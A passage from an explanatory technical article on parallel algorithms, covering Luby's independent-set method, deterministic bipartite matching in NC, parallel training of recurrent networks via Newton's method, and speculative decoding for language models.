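| Random number | 5 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Round 1 | out | in | out | waits | out | in | out |
| Round 2 | | | | in | | | |

B and F have lower numbers than their neighbours, so they join the set, and A, C, E and G drop out. D has no neighbours left and joins in the second round. The greedy method would have chosen A, C, E and G. Both sets are valid, though Luby's is smaller.

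On average, each round removes at least half of the remaining conflicts. To see why, take two conflicting committees, u with d(u) conflicts and v with d(v). If u has the lowest number among all the committees that conflict with u or v (including u and v themselves), then u joins and v drops out, which removes all d(v) of v's conflicts. There are at most d(u) + d(v) such committees, so the chance of this is at least 1/(d(u) + d(v)). The same holds with u and v exchanged. Each conflict therefore adds, on average, at least

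(d(v) + d(u)) / (d(u) + d(v)) = 1

to the count of removed conflicts. This may count a conflict twice, once for each of its committees, so the true number is at least half of the total. After 20 rounds, a list with a million conflicts has fewer than one left on average.

Luby also showed that a variant of the method works without random numbers. It uses about n² lists of numbers prepared in advance. Processors can try every list at once and keep the one that removes the most conflicts.

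Drawing the numbers once, instead of every round, gives the same set that a serial program would choose by taking the committees in order of their numbers. Manuela Fischer and Andreas Noever proved that this version almost always finishes in O(log n) rounds. The greedy method is therefore hard to run in parallel only for unlucky orders, which are very unlikely to come up at random.

Luby's method can also pair people up. If each possible pair is an item, and two items conflict when they share a person, a maximal independent set is a set of pairs to which no other pair can be added without conflict. Amos Israeli and Alon Itai found a randomised algorithm for this in 1986, which takes O(log n) rounds according to *Degree Stability of Parallel Greedy Matching in Random Graphs* (2026). It finds at least half the maximum number of pairs, because each chosen pair can block at most two pairs of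 the best solution. That may be enough for a dating service, but not for a task that requires placing everybody.

### Depth-first search

Depth-first search explores a network by moving to an unvisited neighbour if there is one and backing up otherwise. The links it moves along form a tree. Suppose a network has the links A–B, A–C, B–C and C–D. A search from A may visit B, then C, then D. It may also go from A to C, visit B, back up to C and then visit D. A tree with B and C on separate branches from A isn't valid, because a search that reached B would have gone on to C before backing up.

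Serial programs for depth-first search usually take neighbours in the order the data lists them. In 1985 John Reif proved that deciding which of two vertices such a search reaches first is P-complete. But many uses of depth-first search work with any valid tree. In 1988 Alok Aggarwal and Richard Anderson found a randomised parallel algorithm that builds one, and they later extended it to directed graphs with Ming-Yang Kao.

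Their algorithm builds a valid search tree in parts rather than following the search step by step. It first builds a part whose removal leaves pieces that each contain at most half of the places. It then does the same in all the pieces at once, so a network of a million places needs about 20 rounds. To build each part, it merges many short paths into a few long ones, which requires solving a matching problem, the only step that needed random numbers.

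Some tasks don't need a depth-first tree. Serial programs use one to find nodes whose loss would split the network, but Robert Tarjan and Uzi Vishkin showed in 1985 that any tree connecting all the nodes works.

### Determinants without elimination

The determinant of a square matrix, or table of numbers, is zero exactly when some row is a combination of the others. The usual way to compute it, Gaussian elimination, subtracts multiples of one row from the rows below until the first column has a single nonzero entry, then moves to the next column. A matrix with 1,000 rows takes about 1,000 stages. Each stage needs the results of the one before, but within each early stage, processors can divide up nearly a million subtractions.

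Elimination divides by one entry at each stage, and a very small divisor magnifies rounding errors. Programs therefore use partial pivoting, choosing the row with the largest entry in the current column. In 1989 Stephen Vavasis proved that predicting these choices is P-complete.

László Csanky had already shown in 1976 that a determinant doesn't require elimination. His method uses the powers of the table and their traces, where a trace is the sum of the entries on the main diagonal. If a table A has rows (2, 1) and (4, 5), its trace is 7. Its square has rows (8, 7) and (28, 29), with a trace of 37. For a two-by-two table, the determinant is half the difference between the square of the first trace and the second trace:

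(7² − 37)/2 = 6

The direct calculation, 2 × 5 − 1 × 4, gives the same result.

For a table with n rows, the method needs the traces s₁ to sₙ of the first n powers. Starting from e₀ = 1, it then calculates

eₖ = (eₖ₋₁s₁ − eₖ₋₂s₂ + eₖ₋₃s₃ − …)/k

with the sum ending at e₀sₖ, and eₙ is the determinant. Both parts look serial, but matrix multiplication is associative, so a scan can compute all the powers. The recurrence for the e's is linear once the traces are known, and processors can solve it in parallel too. The whole calculation takes O((log n)²) steps, which puts determinants in NC.

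For 1,000 rows, the method replaces elimination's 1,000 stages with about 100 steps, ignoring constant factors. But it multiplies about a thousand pairs of matrices, which takes some 3,000 times as many multiplications as elimination. Rounding also makes it inaccurate, because it subtracts huge numbers to get a much smaller one. Scientific programs still use elimination with pivoting, and speed it up by doing the subtractions within each stage in parallel.

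Csanky's method also uses division, which causes trouble in some kinds of exact arithmetic. An algorithm by Stuart Berkowitz uses only additions and multiplications, according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

### Pairing workers with jobs

Suppose worker 1 can do jobs A and B, worker 2 can do A and C, and worker 3 can do B and C. The task is to give each worker a different job. Theorists call a complete assignment a perfect matching, and they call it bipartite because each pair takes one member from each of two groups, here workers and jobs.

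If worker 1 takes B and worker 2 takes C, no job is left that worker 3 can do, although A is free. Moving worker 1 to A frees B for worker 3. The chain 3–B–1–A is called an augmenting path. It runs from a worker without a job to a free job, and every second link is a current assignment. Swapping the assigned and unassigned links along the path gives one more worker a job.

The classical algorithms look for one augmenting path after another. Worker 3 could also have taken C, with worker 2 moving to A, and later paths depend on which change the algorithm made. Limaye and Husfeldt point out that there is no obvious way to predict these changes. Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues write in *Bipartite Matching is in NC* (2026) that the approach "appears inherently sequential". The best known parallel version takes O(n^(2/3)) time, or about 10,000 steps for a million workers, ignoring constant factors.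 That is far fewer than a million steps, but (log₂ n)² steps would be only about 400.

#### Turning pairings into algebra

In 1979 Lovász avoided augmenting paths by using the determinant of a matrix with a row for each worker and a column for each job. Each entry is a different variable if the worker can do the job, and zero otherwise.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | a | b | 0 |
| Worker 2 | c | 0 | d |
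| Worker 3 | 0 | e | f |

Its determinant is −ade − bcf. The product ade stands for the pairing 1–A, 2–C, 3–B, and bcf stands for 1–B, 2–A, 3–C. These are the only two complete pairings. In general, every complete pairing contributes one product, with a plus or minus sign.

If every letter is 1, the determinant here is −2, which correctly shows that a pairing exists. But pairings can cancel. If two workers can each do both jobs, the two-by-two table of ones has determinant 1 − 1 = 0. With random numbers instead, such as 3 and 7 in the first row and 5 and 2 in the second, the determinant is 6 − 35 = −29.

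Limaye and Husfeldt describe a version in which the random numbers run from 1 to 100n and the chance of missing a complete pairing is at most 1%. Ten independent tests reduce that bound to one in 10²⁰. A nonzero result is always right, because without a complete pairing there are no products to add up.

A simpler sum would give every product a plus sign. This sum is the permanent of the table, and with every letter set to one it counts the pairings without cancellation. But permanents are far harder to compute than determinants. Computational Complexity reports that in November 2026 Anthropic published a proof that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any power of n.

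#### Finding the pairing

Lovász's test shows whether a complete pairing exists but does not find one. The obvious way to find one is to delete a possible pair, test whether the others still allow a complete pairing, restore the deleted pair if they don't, and go on to the next. Each test depends on the earlier deletions. Testing all the pairs separately at the same time doesn't show which ones to keep. In the example with three workers, each of the six possible pairs belongs to some complete pairing, so every test gives the same answer.

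Karp, Eli Upfal and Wigderson solved this problem with a randomised parallel algorithm in 1986. A year later Ketan Mulmuley, Umesh Vazirani and Vijay Vazirani found a simpler one, which gives each possible pair a random weight in the hope that only one complete pairing has the lowest total. All the processors can then search for that pairing without coordinating.

Suppose the costs are 2 for 1–A, 5 for 1–B, 1 for 2–A, 4 for 2–C, 6 for 3–B and 3 for 3–C. The two pairings cost 12 and 9. If each letter is 2 raised to the cost of its pair, the determinant is −2¹² − 2⁹ = −4,608. The highest power of 2 that divides this number is 2⁹, so the cheapest pairing costs 9.

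To test the pair 1–B, a processor deletes worker 1's row and job B's column. The remaining determinant is cf = 2¹ × 2³ = 2⁴. Multiplying by 2⁵ for the pair itself gives 2⁹, and dividing by 2⁹ leaves 1, which is odd, so 1–B belongs to the minimum-weight pairing. For 1–A, the same steps leave −8, which is even, so 1–A does not. Separate sets of processors can test all the pairs at the same time.

The method fails if two complete pairings tie for the lowest total weight. Suppose 20 workers can all do any of 20 jobs, and each of the 400 worker-job pairs gets a random whole-number weight from 1 to 800. There is at least an even chance that only one pairing has the lowest total. Enormous numbers of pairings must still share the same total, because there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ complete pairings and no total exceeds 16,000.

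Mulmuley, Vazirani and Vazirani proved this with their Isolation Lemma. If the costs of all pairs but one are fixed, the cheapest pairing that includes the remaining pair and the cheapest that leaves it out tie for at most one value of that pair's cost, so the chance of such a tie is at most 1 in 800. Two pairings that tie for cheapest differ in some pair, so this kind of tie occurs for that pair. Adding the chances for all 400 pairs shows that the chance of any tie for cheapest is at most one half. Repeating the whole method with new costs makes failure as unlikely as necessary.

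### Removing the random numbers

By 1987, then, a randomised parallel algorithm could find a complete pairing in polylogarithmic time. Removing the random numbers took another 39 years.

Stephen Fenner, Rohit Gurjar and Thomas Thierauf came close in 2016. They looked at the loops formed by combining two pairings, such as 1–A–2–C–3–B–1 in the example, where the links alternate between the pairings. If both pairings have the lowest cost, their links in each loop must have the same total cost, because otherwise switching links around the loop would give a lower-cost pairing. So if the two totals differ in every possible loop, only one pairing has the lowest cost.

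A large network has too many loops to unbalance at once with small weights, so Fenner, Gurjar and Thierauf work in rounds. The first round unbalances the shortest loops and keeps only the pairs that belong to some minimum-weight pairing, which breaks those loops. Each later round handles loops up to twice as long, of which at most about n⁴ remain once the shorter ones are gone. After log n rounds, only a single pairing is left.

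In each round, at least one of a polynomial number of cost lists works. But without random numbers, the algorithm could not determine which pairs survived a round before starting the next, so it had to try every combination of lists from all the rounds. This takes about n^(log n) processors, or around 10³⁰ for n = 1,000.

In June 2026, Chatterjee and colleagues supplied the missing step, a way to compute the total weight of the lightest pairing without random numbers. At the end of each round, the algorithm lowers the weight of one pair by 1 and recomputes the total. If the total drops by 1, the pair belongs to some lightest pairing. Processors can test all the pairs at once, so the algorithm no longer has to try every combination. It finds a complete pairing in O((log n)³) time with a polynomial number of processors.

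#### A table without cancellations

Their basic test ignores costs and replaces each random number with a fixed block of numbers. For the example with three workers, it works as follows.

1. Start with the table of ones and zeros that has a row for each worker and a column for each job.
2. Give each worker two extra columns, with a 1 in that worker's row and zeros elsewhere. The table now has three rows and nine columns.
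3. Replace each 1 with a block of 75 rows and 28 columns, and each 0 with an equally large block of zeros. Each column of a block contains the powers 1, x, x² and so on up to x⁷⁴ of some number x. Blocks in the same column of the small table are identical, while blocks in different columns use different values of x.
4. Check whether any of the resulting 225 rows is a combination of the others. Processors can do this in O((log n)²) time.

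A complete pairing exists exactly when no row is a combination of the others. The proof relies on Philip Hall's 1935 theorem that every worker can have a different job if and only if every group of workers can do at least as many jobs between them as it has members.

Suppose two of the workers can do only job A. Together they have 150 rows. The nonzero entries in these rows lie in 140 columns, 28 for job A and 4 × 28 = 112 for the two workers' extra blocks. Because there are more rows than columns, at least one row must be a linear combination of the others.

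Proving that dependent rows always imply that such a group exists is harder. If the rows are dependent, some combination of them sums to zero in every column. The multipliers for one worker's 75 rows are the coefficients of a polynomial, such as 3 + 2x + x². The other workers have zeros in that worker's extra columns, so the worker's polynomial must be zero at every x those columns use. In a job's columns, the polynomials of the workers who can do the job must sum to zero.

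The extra columns prevent them from doing so by cancelling each other everywhere, the way the two products did in the table of ones. A result that Venkatesan Guruswami and Swastik Kopparty proved for error-correcting codes shows that polynomials can't cancel when each is zero at so many different points.

The same result limits the number of zeros. If s workers have nonzero polynomials, those polynomials and their sums can account for fewer than s × n blocks of zeros. The extra columns take up s × (n − 1) of these blocks, leaving fewer than s for the jobs. The s workers can therefore do fewer than s jobs between them, so by Hall's theorem there is no complete pairing.

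To include costs, Chatterjee and colleagues multiply each job block by a variable t raised to the cost of that pair. The determinant they compute is then a polynomial in t. Cancellation can change its highest power only slightly, so for a table of this size, dividing that power by 56 and rounding would give the highest total cost. In practice, they need larger blocks to keep the error below one half, and the divisor is twice the number of columns in a block.

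#### Where the idea came from

Chatterjee and colleagues started with an algorithm for error-correcting codes by Joshua Brakensiek, Yeyuan Chen, Manik Dhar and Zihan Zhang. They first used it to find a somewhat different matching algorithm, then asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extend their reduction to a more general problem. The model did so, and its extension inspired the table described above.

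Chen commented on the result under Aaronson's blog post *Bipartite matching is in NC!* from the same month. He could reproduce the first part of the result knowing only that his own paper had inspired it. He gave GPT-5.5 Pro the same hint and was surprised that it failed.

### What the 2026 result changes

Parallel alternatives to augmenting paths had existed for decades, so the 2026 algorithm did not turn a serial problem into a parallel one. Oded Goldreich, in a commentary that shares the paper's title, *Bipartite Matching is in NC*, describes the advance as using no random numbers while keeping the number of processors polynomial. Aaronson says removing randomness has very little direct practical importance, since computers have excellent sources of random numbers.

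The algorithm also needs far too many operations to be practical. *On the CGGRT Criterion for Detecting Bipartite Perfect Matchings in NC* (Kopparty and Saraf, 2026) gives a simpler test with a smaller table. For 100 workers and 100 jobs, the table has about two million rows and two million columns, instead of ten billion of each, but that is still four trillion entries. A good serial algorithm based on augmenting paths needs about n^2.5 operations, or 100,000, again ignoring constant factors. Filling in the table would take 40 million times as many.

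#### Depth-first search and maximum flow

The new algorithm also lets other methods that use matching work without random numbers. Chatterjee and colleagues list building a depth-first search tree among the problems now in NC. This applies to finding any valid tree, but the version with a fixed order is still P-complete. Aggarwal and Anderson's method takes about (log n)³ times as long as matching. If matching takes (log n)³ steps, the search takes (log n)⁶, which is about 64 million steps for a network with a million places. If that network had a few million links, a single processor could search it in fewer steps.

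For maximum flow, the answer depends on the capacities of the pipes. If every capacity is 0 or 1, the problem reduces to matching and is now known to be in NC. Greg McLellan, another commenter on Aaronson's post, explains the reduction. It matches each pipe that carries a unit of flow with the pipe that carries it next. A pipe that is neither at the start nor at the end of the network can instead be matched with itself, which means it stays empty.

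Five pipes of capacity 1 can replace one pipe of capacity 5, so the method also works for larger capacities as long as they are at most polynomial in the size of the network. But a capacity with 30 binary digits can require a billion pipes, and maximum flow with capacities written in binary remains P-complete.

#### Pairs within a single group

The 2026 proof does not cover general matching, in which any two people in one group may be able to form a pair. Hall's condition does not guarantee that everyone can be paired there. Suppose six people are split into two trios, and each person can pair only with the other two in their trio. Every set of people has at least as many possible partners as members, but each trio has an odd number of people, so somebody is always left over.

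The randomised algorithms of the 1980s also work for general matching. The best known deterministic algorithm, found by Ola Svensson and Jakub Tarnawski in 2017, takes O((log n)³) time on n^O((log n)²) processors. Whether general matching has a deterministic NC algorithm still appears to be open. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists an almost-linear-time algorithm for general matching among OpenAI's results of October 2026. That algorithm reduces total work, and the list has no NC algorithm for the problem.

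#### Faster matching in practice

Programmers who need fast matching still use augmenting paths but have reorganised the search for them. *X-Wim* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the complete pairing with the highest total value. The algorithm normally looks for one path at a time and updates shared data after each step. The program in *X-Wim* looks for several paths at once, provided they have no worker or job in common, and avoids most of the shared updates.

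On one core, the program is up to 9.93 times as fast as the best earlier programs, so part of its advantage does not come from parallelism. In tests on up to 96 cores, doubling the number of threads made it 1.7 times as fast on average. If that rate holds from one core to 96, the speedup is about 33, and the Karp–Flatt formula gives an effective serial fraction of 2%.

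## Recurrent neural networks, simulation and text generation

A scan can combine the steps of a recurrence in advance only if the formula for the combined steps stays short, and in many long computations it doesn't. A recurrent neural network applies a nonlinear function to its internal state at every word it reads, and combining two such steps gives a more complicated function. Most simulations have the same problem. A language model writing text has a different problem, because it can't generate a word until it has generated the one before.

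### Dropping the recurrence

A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, called its state, and updates it for each new token (a word or part of a word). Each update depends on the previous one, so training the network on a text of 2,048 tokens takes 2,048 state updates in sequence. Processors can share the arithmetic within an update, or work on several texts at once, but they can't reduce the number of sequential updates.

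In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues proposed the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. Their reason, as quoted in *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (Gonzalez, 2026), was that the "inherently sequential nature" of recurrent networks "precludes parallelization within training examples".

Each layer of a transformer gives every token a new list of numbers, calculated as a weighted average over the layer below, for that token and all earlier ones. The weights depend on how well the tokens' lists match. This operation, called attention, uses no other result from the same layer and carries no state from one token to the next, so processors can handle all 2,048 tokens at once. The layers still have to run in order, but a transformer with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) may have only 32 layers.

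The shorter chain requires extra work. The 2,048 tokens form about 2.1 million pairs, and attention compares every pair in every layer. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of pairs.

A transformer is a different model from a recurrent network, not a faster way to compute the same states. It could replace recurrent networks because people wanted good predictions of text and did not need those states.

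Transformer training can run in parallel because the whole text already exists. The model predicts the tenth token from the nine real tokens before it, and it can predict the thousandth at the same time. When it writes new text, it must produce the ninth token before it can predict the tenth, so generation is still serial.

State space models keep the recurrence but make it linear:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

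Here h is the state, x is the input, and A and B are matrices. In Mamba, a 2023 model of this type, the matrices can depend on the current token but not on the previous state, so a scan can compute all the states during training.

The scan has to multiply the A matrices together. For a state of 4,096 numbers, a full matrix has nearly 17 million entries, and multiplying two of them in the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications. Mamba therefore uses diagonal matrices, in which each number in the state depends only on its own previous value and the input. Multiplying two of these takes 4,096 multiplications.

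A state space model that generates text only has to store its current state, while a transformer stores data on every earlier token. But a linear recurrence can't compute everything a nonlinear one can, so researchers have also looked for ways to run nonlinear recurrences in parallel.

### Guessing every value and correcting the guesses

Take a recurrence in which each value is a tenth of the square of the one before, plus 1:

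xₜ = xₜ₋₁²/10 + 1

Starting from 5, the first three values are 3.5, 2.225 and 1.4950625. The formula for the second value contains the starting value raised to the power 4, the formula for the third contains it raised to the power 8, and the formula for the thousandth contains it raised to the power 2¹⁰⁰⁰. One arithmetic operation can at most double the highest power, so computing the thousandth value exactly, for any starting value, takes at least 1,000 steps, however many processors share the arithmetic. Gonzalez credits Laurent Hyafil and H. T. Kung with showing in 1975 that parallel processors speed up linear recurrences but not, in general, nonlinear ones of this kind.

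Accepting values that are correct to a chosen number of digits avoids this limit. The three steps form a system of equations, x₁ = f(5), x₂ = f(x₁) and x₃ = f(x₂), where f is the rule. Newton's method starts with a guess for every unknown. It replaces the curve f with its tangent line at each guess, solves the resulting linear equations, and uses the solution as the next guess.

Suppose the guess is 3 for all three values. At 3, the rule gives 1.9 and its slope is 0.6, so the line is 0.6x + 0.1. The first step starts from the known value 5, where the line is x − 1.5. The three steps, written as (multiplier, addend) pairs, are (1, −1.5), (0.6, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1). A scan combines them into (1, −1.5), (0.6, −0.8) and (0.36, −0.38). Applying these to 5 gives 3.5, 2.2 and 1.42.

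In the second round, the lines touch the curve at the new guesses. The line at 3.5 is 0.7x − 0.225, and the line at 2.2 is 0.44x + 0.516. Solving again gives 2.225 and 1.495.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Round 1 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.42 |
| Round 2 | 3.5 | 2.225 | 1.495 |
| Round 3 | 3.5 | 2.225 | 1.4950625 |

In general, each round calculates

new xₜ = f(old xₜ₋₁) + slope × (new xₜ₋₁ − old xₜ₋₁)

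with the slope taken at the old xₜ₋₁. Every round makes at least one more value exactly right, so the method never needs more rounds than there are steps. Three rounds for three steps save nothing. But if the same recurrence runs for 1,000 steps, four rounds bring every value to within a millionth of the right answer. A scan of 1,000 items takes ten combining steps, so the four scans take about 40 steps in a row instead of 1,000.

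#### Origins in simulation

Simulation specialists developed similar methods first. In 2001 Jacques-Louis Lions, Yvon Maday and Gabriel Turinici published Parareal, which divides simulated time among processors. It uses an accurate but slow simulation program and a crude but fast one. The crude program first runs through the whole period to get a rough state for the start of each time slice. The accurate program then simulates all the slices at once from those rough states. Finally, the crude program runs through the period again, with a correction at the end of each slice:

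new end = accurate(old start) + crude(new start) − crude(old start)

This has the same form as Newton's method, except that the difference between two crude runs replaces the slope multiplied by the change. Martin Gander and Stefan Vandewalle pointed out the connection in 2007.

Suppose an accurate simulation takes 100 hours on one processor. With 100 processors, each simulates one slice of the period in an hour. If the crude program takes a minute per slice, it needs 100 minutes for the whole period. Four rounds and the first crude run then take 12 hours and 20 minutes, a speedup of about 8. Even if the crude program took no time, four rounds would limit the speedup to 25.

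Two groups combined Newton's method with a scan in 2023, although Gonzalez found that all the necessary ideas had been in the literature for at least thirty years. Gonzalez thinks one likely reason for the delay is that the ideas were scattered across several research communities. A round of Newton's method was also slow on older machines with few processors.

### ParaRNN

Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, used this approach at Apple to train recurrent language models with 7 billion parameters. They adapted two classic nonlinear networks, the GRU and the LSTM. They computed the first guess by applying the network to each token with a state of zeros, which processors can do for all tokens at once. Three rounds of Newton's method were then enough for both untrained and trained networks.

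Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how each state affected the errors in the model's predictions. Once the states are known, the backward pass is a linear recurrence even for a nonlinear network, so a single scan can compute it.

The parallel program ran up to 665 times as fast as a simple step-by-step program. The following table gives the models' perplexity at two sizes. A perplexity of 10 means that a model is about as uncertain about the next token as if it had to pick from 10 equally likely ones, so lower is better.

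| Model | 400 million parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 16.5 | 8.6 |
| LSTM (ParaRNN) | 18.4 | 9.2 |
| GRU (ParaRNN) | 18.6 | 9.2 |
| Transformer | 17.0 | 9.6 |

At 7 billion parameters, the GRU also beat the transformer on five of six standard tests. Mamba2, whose recurrence is linear, came first or tied for first on all six. The results show that nonlinear recurrent networks can be competitive at this size, but not that nonlinearity improves performance on ordinary language tasks.

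The method requires extra arithmetic. ParaRNN needs three scans where a linear model needs one, and it also calculates new slopes in each round. A training step for the 7-billion-parameter GRU took 613 milliseconds, compared with 520 for the transformer.

Danieli and colleagues also had to restrict the networks. For a state with many numbers, the slope is a matrix, so they gave the GRU and LSTM diagonal matrices, as in Mamba. This stops the numbers in the state from influencing one another within the recurrence, although later layers mix them. ParaRNN therefore does not make the original GRU and LSTM practical to train at this scale.

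A faster sequential program would also reduce the 665-fold advantage. In *Switching Linear Attention*, Lee, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) designed a new nonlinear recurrent layer and explain how Newton's method could run it in parallel. But they used a fast sequential program in their experiments, because earlier parallel programs would have needed too much memory and they have not yet optimised their own parallel version.

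### Which recurrences need few rounds

Some recurrences need almost as many rounds as they have steps. *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues, 2025) relates the number of rounds to what happens to small disturbances. In the squaring example, the values approach 1.127, where the slope is about 0.23. A small change in one value there changes the next by about 23% as much, and after ten steps less than a millionth of the change remains.

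The largest Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the long-run average of the natural logarithm of this factor. If the state has many numbers, λ is the average for the disturbance that grows fastest. In the example, λ is about −1.5. Gonzalez and colleagues call a system predictable if λ is negative. If disturbances double at every step, λ is 0.69, and an error of a millionth grows to more than 1 in 20 steps.

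Newton's method adjusts a guessed path to remove the mismatch between each value and the one the rule computes from the previous value. If the first value is off by a millionth but every later value follows the rule exactly, the total mismatch is a millionth. In a predictable system, the whole path is then nearly right. If disturbances double at every step, the path is useless after 20 steps, even though the mismatch is just as small.

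Gonzalez and colleagues express this with a number μ, which is close to zero when a tiny mismatch can hide a large error. For T steps, they prove that

(1/a) × (e^λ − 1)/(e^(λT) − 1) ≤ √μ ≤ (1/b) × e^(−λ(T − 1))

where a and b allow for temporary departures from the average. When λ is negative, the left side never falls below (1 − e^λ)/a, however long the chain. When disturbances double at every step and b is 1, the right side for 100 steps is 2⁻⁹⁹, or about 10⁻³⁰.

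For predictable systems, the number of rounds then grows at most in proportion to log T. Each round's scan takes time proportional to log T, so the total time is at most of order (log T)². This bound holds provided the guesses do not first get worse by a factor that grows with T. Gonzalez and colleagues rule this out when disturbances die out quickly enough.

Tests of the theory used recurrent networks with adjustable λ. For sequences of 1,000 steps, the number of rounds rose sharply as λ passed zero. On an Nvidia H100 processor, the parallel method was about ten times as fast as step-by-step evaluation for predictable networks, but about ten times slower for chaotic ones.

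Since λ is an average, a system can amplify disturbances for a while and still be predictable. Gonzalez and colleagues simulated a particle moving under random forces in a landscape with two valleys. Disturbances shrink in the valleys and grow on the ridge between them, but the particle spends most of its time in the valleys, so λ is negative (−0.0145). As they lengthened the simulation, the number of rounds grew more slowly than the number of steps.

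#### Chaotic systems and their observers

In another experiment, they compared nine chaotic systems with "observers" of those systems. An observer is a program that estimates a system's full state from partial measurements and corrects its estimate as new measurements come in. The corrections make disturbances die out. Each run had 30,000 steps. The results for four of the systems were as follows.

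| System | λ | Rounds | λ of observer | Rounds for observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | 1.02 | 30,000 | −6.28 | 3 |
| Nosé–Hoover thermostat | 0.02 | 29,765 | −0.13 | 3 |
| ABC | 0.16 | 4,243 | −0.08 | 3 |
| Chua's circuit | 0.02 | 697 | −1.37 | 14 |

The sign of λ separates the fast cases from the slow ones, but its size predicts the number of rounds poorly. Chua's circuit and the Nosé–Hoover thermostat have about the same λ, yet one takes 697 rounds and the other nearly 30,000. Even 697 rounds save little time, because each round scans 30,000 items in about 15 combining steps, for a total of more than 10,000 sequential steps.

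An observer needs measurements of the real system, so running the observer in parallel helps to reconstruct the past but not to predict the future of a chaotic system. Weather is chaotic, so the method is unlikely to speed up a long weather simulation.

#### When disturbances die out quickly

The Jacobi method is a simpler way to run some predictable systems in parallel. It treats every slope as zero, so each round applies the rule to all the previous guesses at once, without a scan. *A Unifying Framework for Parallelizing Sequential Models with Linear Dynamical Systems* (Gonzalez, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) compares Newton's method with this and other variants that need less computation per round.

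In the squaring example with 1,000 steps, the Jacobi method brings every value to within a millionth of the correct one in 11 rounds, which is fewer sequential steps than the 40 or so that Newton's method needs. Eleven rounds are enough because the thousandth value hardly depends on anything more than 11 steps earlier. If each step passed on 99% of a disturbance, the Jacobi method would need all 1,000 rounds, but Newton's method could still finish in a few if the rule were close to linear. Newton's method is therefore most useful for systems in which disturbances die out slowly.

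ParaRNN's design helps keep the number of rounds low. Danieli and colleagues limit the size of some of the network's parameters to stop its states from growing out of control. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute ParaRNN's fast convergence to this limit, because it also makes disturbances shrink.

### Drafting text and checking it

A language model normally needs one run per token to generate text. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) reduces the number of runs a large model needs by having a small model draft several tokens for it to check. The large model can check them all at once because, as in training, the tokens already exist. Checking several tokens takes about as long as producing one, since a large model often spends more time fetching its parameters from memory than doing arithmetic.

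The checking rule leaves the large model's output probabilities unchanged. Suppose the next word is either "yes" or "no", with probabilities of 80% and 20% under the small model and 60% and 40% under the large one. The small model picks a word at random according to its probabilities. The rule always accepts "no", because it is at least as likely under the large model as under the small one. It accepts "yes" with a probability of 60/80, or 75%.

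The small model therefore drafts "yes" and has it accepted 60% of the time, and drafts "no" 20% of the time. In the remaining 20% of cases, the large model rejects "yes" and replaces it with "no", the only word whose probability the small model had set too low. The final probabilities are 60% and 40%, the same as the large model's. In practice, rounding can still change the text. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Speculative Decoding* that the length of a model's answers varied with the number of requests it processed at once, even without drafting.

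#### Tokens per check

The acceptance rate α is the probability that the large model accepts a drafted token, 80% in the example. Suppose it is the same for every token and independent of the others, and the small model drafts γ tokens at a time. Each check yields at least one token, because the large model either replaces the first draft it rejects or, if it accepts them all, adds one of its own. It yields a second token if the first draft passes, which has probability α, and a third if the first two pass, which has probability α². The expected number of tokens per check is therefore

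1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1))/(1 − α)

With α = 0.8 and five drafts, this is 3.69. More drafts can't raise it above 1/(1 − α), which is 5. This limit has the same form as Amdahl's 1/f, with the rejection rate 1 − α in place of the serial fraction f. The limit is specific to the pair of models and the type of text, and a better small model raises it.

The small model also takes time. If one of its runs takes a fraction c of the time of a large-model run, drafting and checking together take 1 + γc times as long as one large-model run. The speedup is therefore the expected number of tokens divided by 1 + γc. With c = 0.05, the speedup in the example is 3.69/1.25 = 2.95.

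The total work rises because the large model evaluates six positions to produce an average of 3.69 tokens. Leviathan and colleagues give the following figures, which exclude the small model's computation.

| Acceptance rate | Drafts per check | Speedup | Arithmetic, relative to ordinary generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 1.96 | 1.53 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2.44 | 1.23 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 3.69 | 1.63 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.86 | 1.60 |

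In tests on translation and summarisation, an 11-billion-parameter model ran two to three times as fast with drafting. Even drafting from a table of the word that most often follows each word made translation 1.25 times as fast, with an acceptance rate of about 20%.

#### Recent speedups

Drafting is now common. *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (Zhou, Nie and colleagues, 2026) lists several recent models with drafting components, including Qwen3.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In the paper's tests on the smaller Qwen3-8B, the best drafting method gave an average speedup of 3.26 times over ten sets of tasks.

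Zhou and colleagues also found that published comparisons exaggerate the differences between methods. On a set of school mathematics problems, the published speedups of four methods differed by up to 4.6. The gap fell to 2.8 when they tested the methods on one system, and to 1.5 when they also retrained the drafting components on the same data.

A high acceptance rate doesn't guarantee a large speedup if drafting is slow. Liu and colleagues report acceptance rates of 75% for a model with 70 billion parameters and 81% for one with 8 billion, each with a small model drafting three tokens at a time. But a run of the small model took about 12.5% as long as a run of the 70-billion-parameter model, and an estimated 37.5% as long as a run of the 8-billion-parameter model. The formula of Leviathan and colleagues gives speedups of about 2.0 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 1.4 for the 8-billion-parameter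 model, and the larger model also gained more in the tests.

The speedup also shrinks when a system serves many users, because its processors then have less idle capacity for checking drafts. In another test by Liu and colleagues, the speedup fell from 1.73 with one request at a time to 1.21 with 128. Zeng and Zanette (2026), in *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think*, found that with 64 requests at a time, two recent drafting methods were slower than ordinary generation, while their own was still 1.19 to 1.28 times as fast.

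#### Limits on drafting

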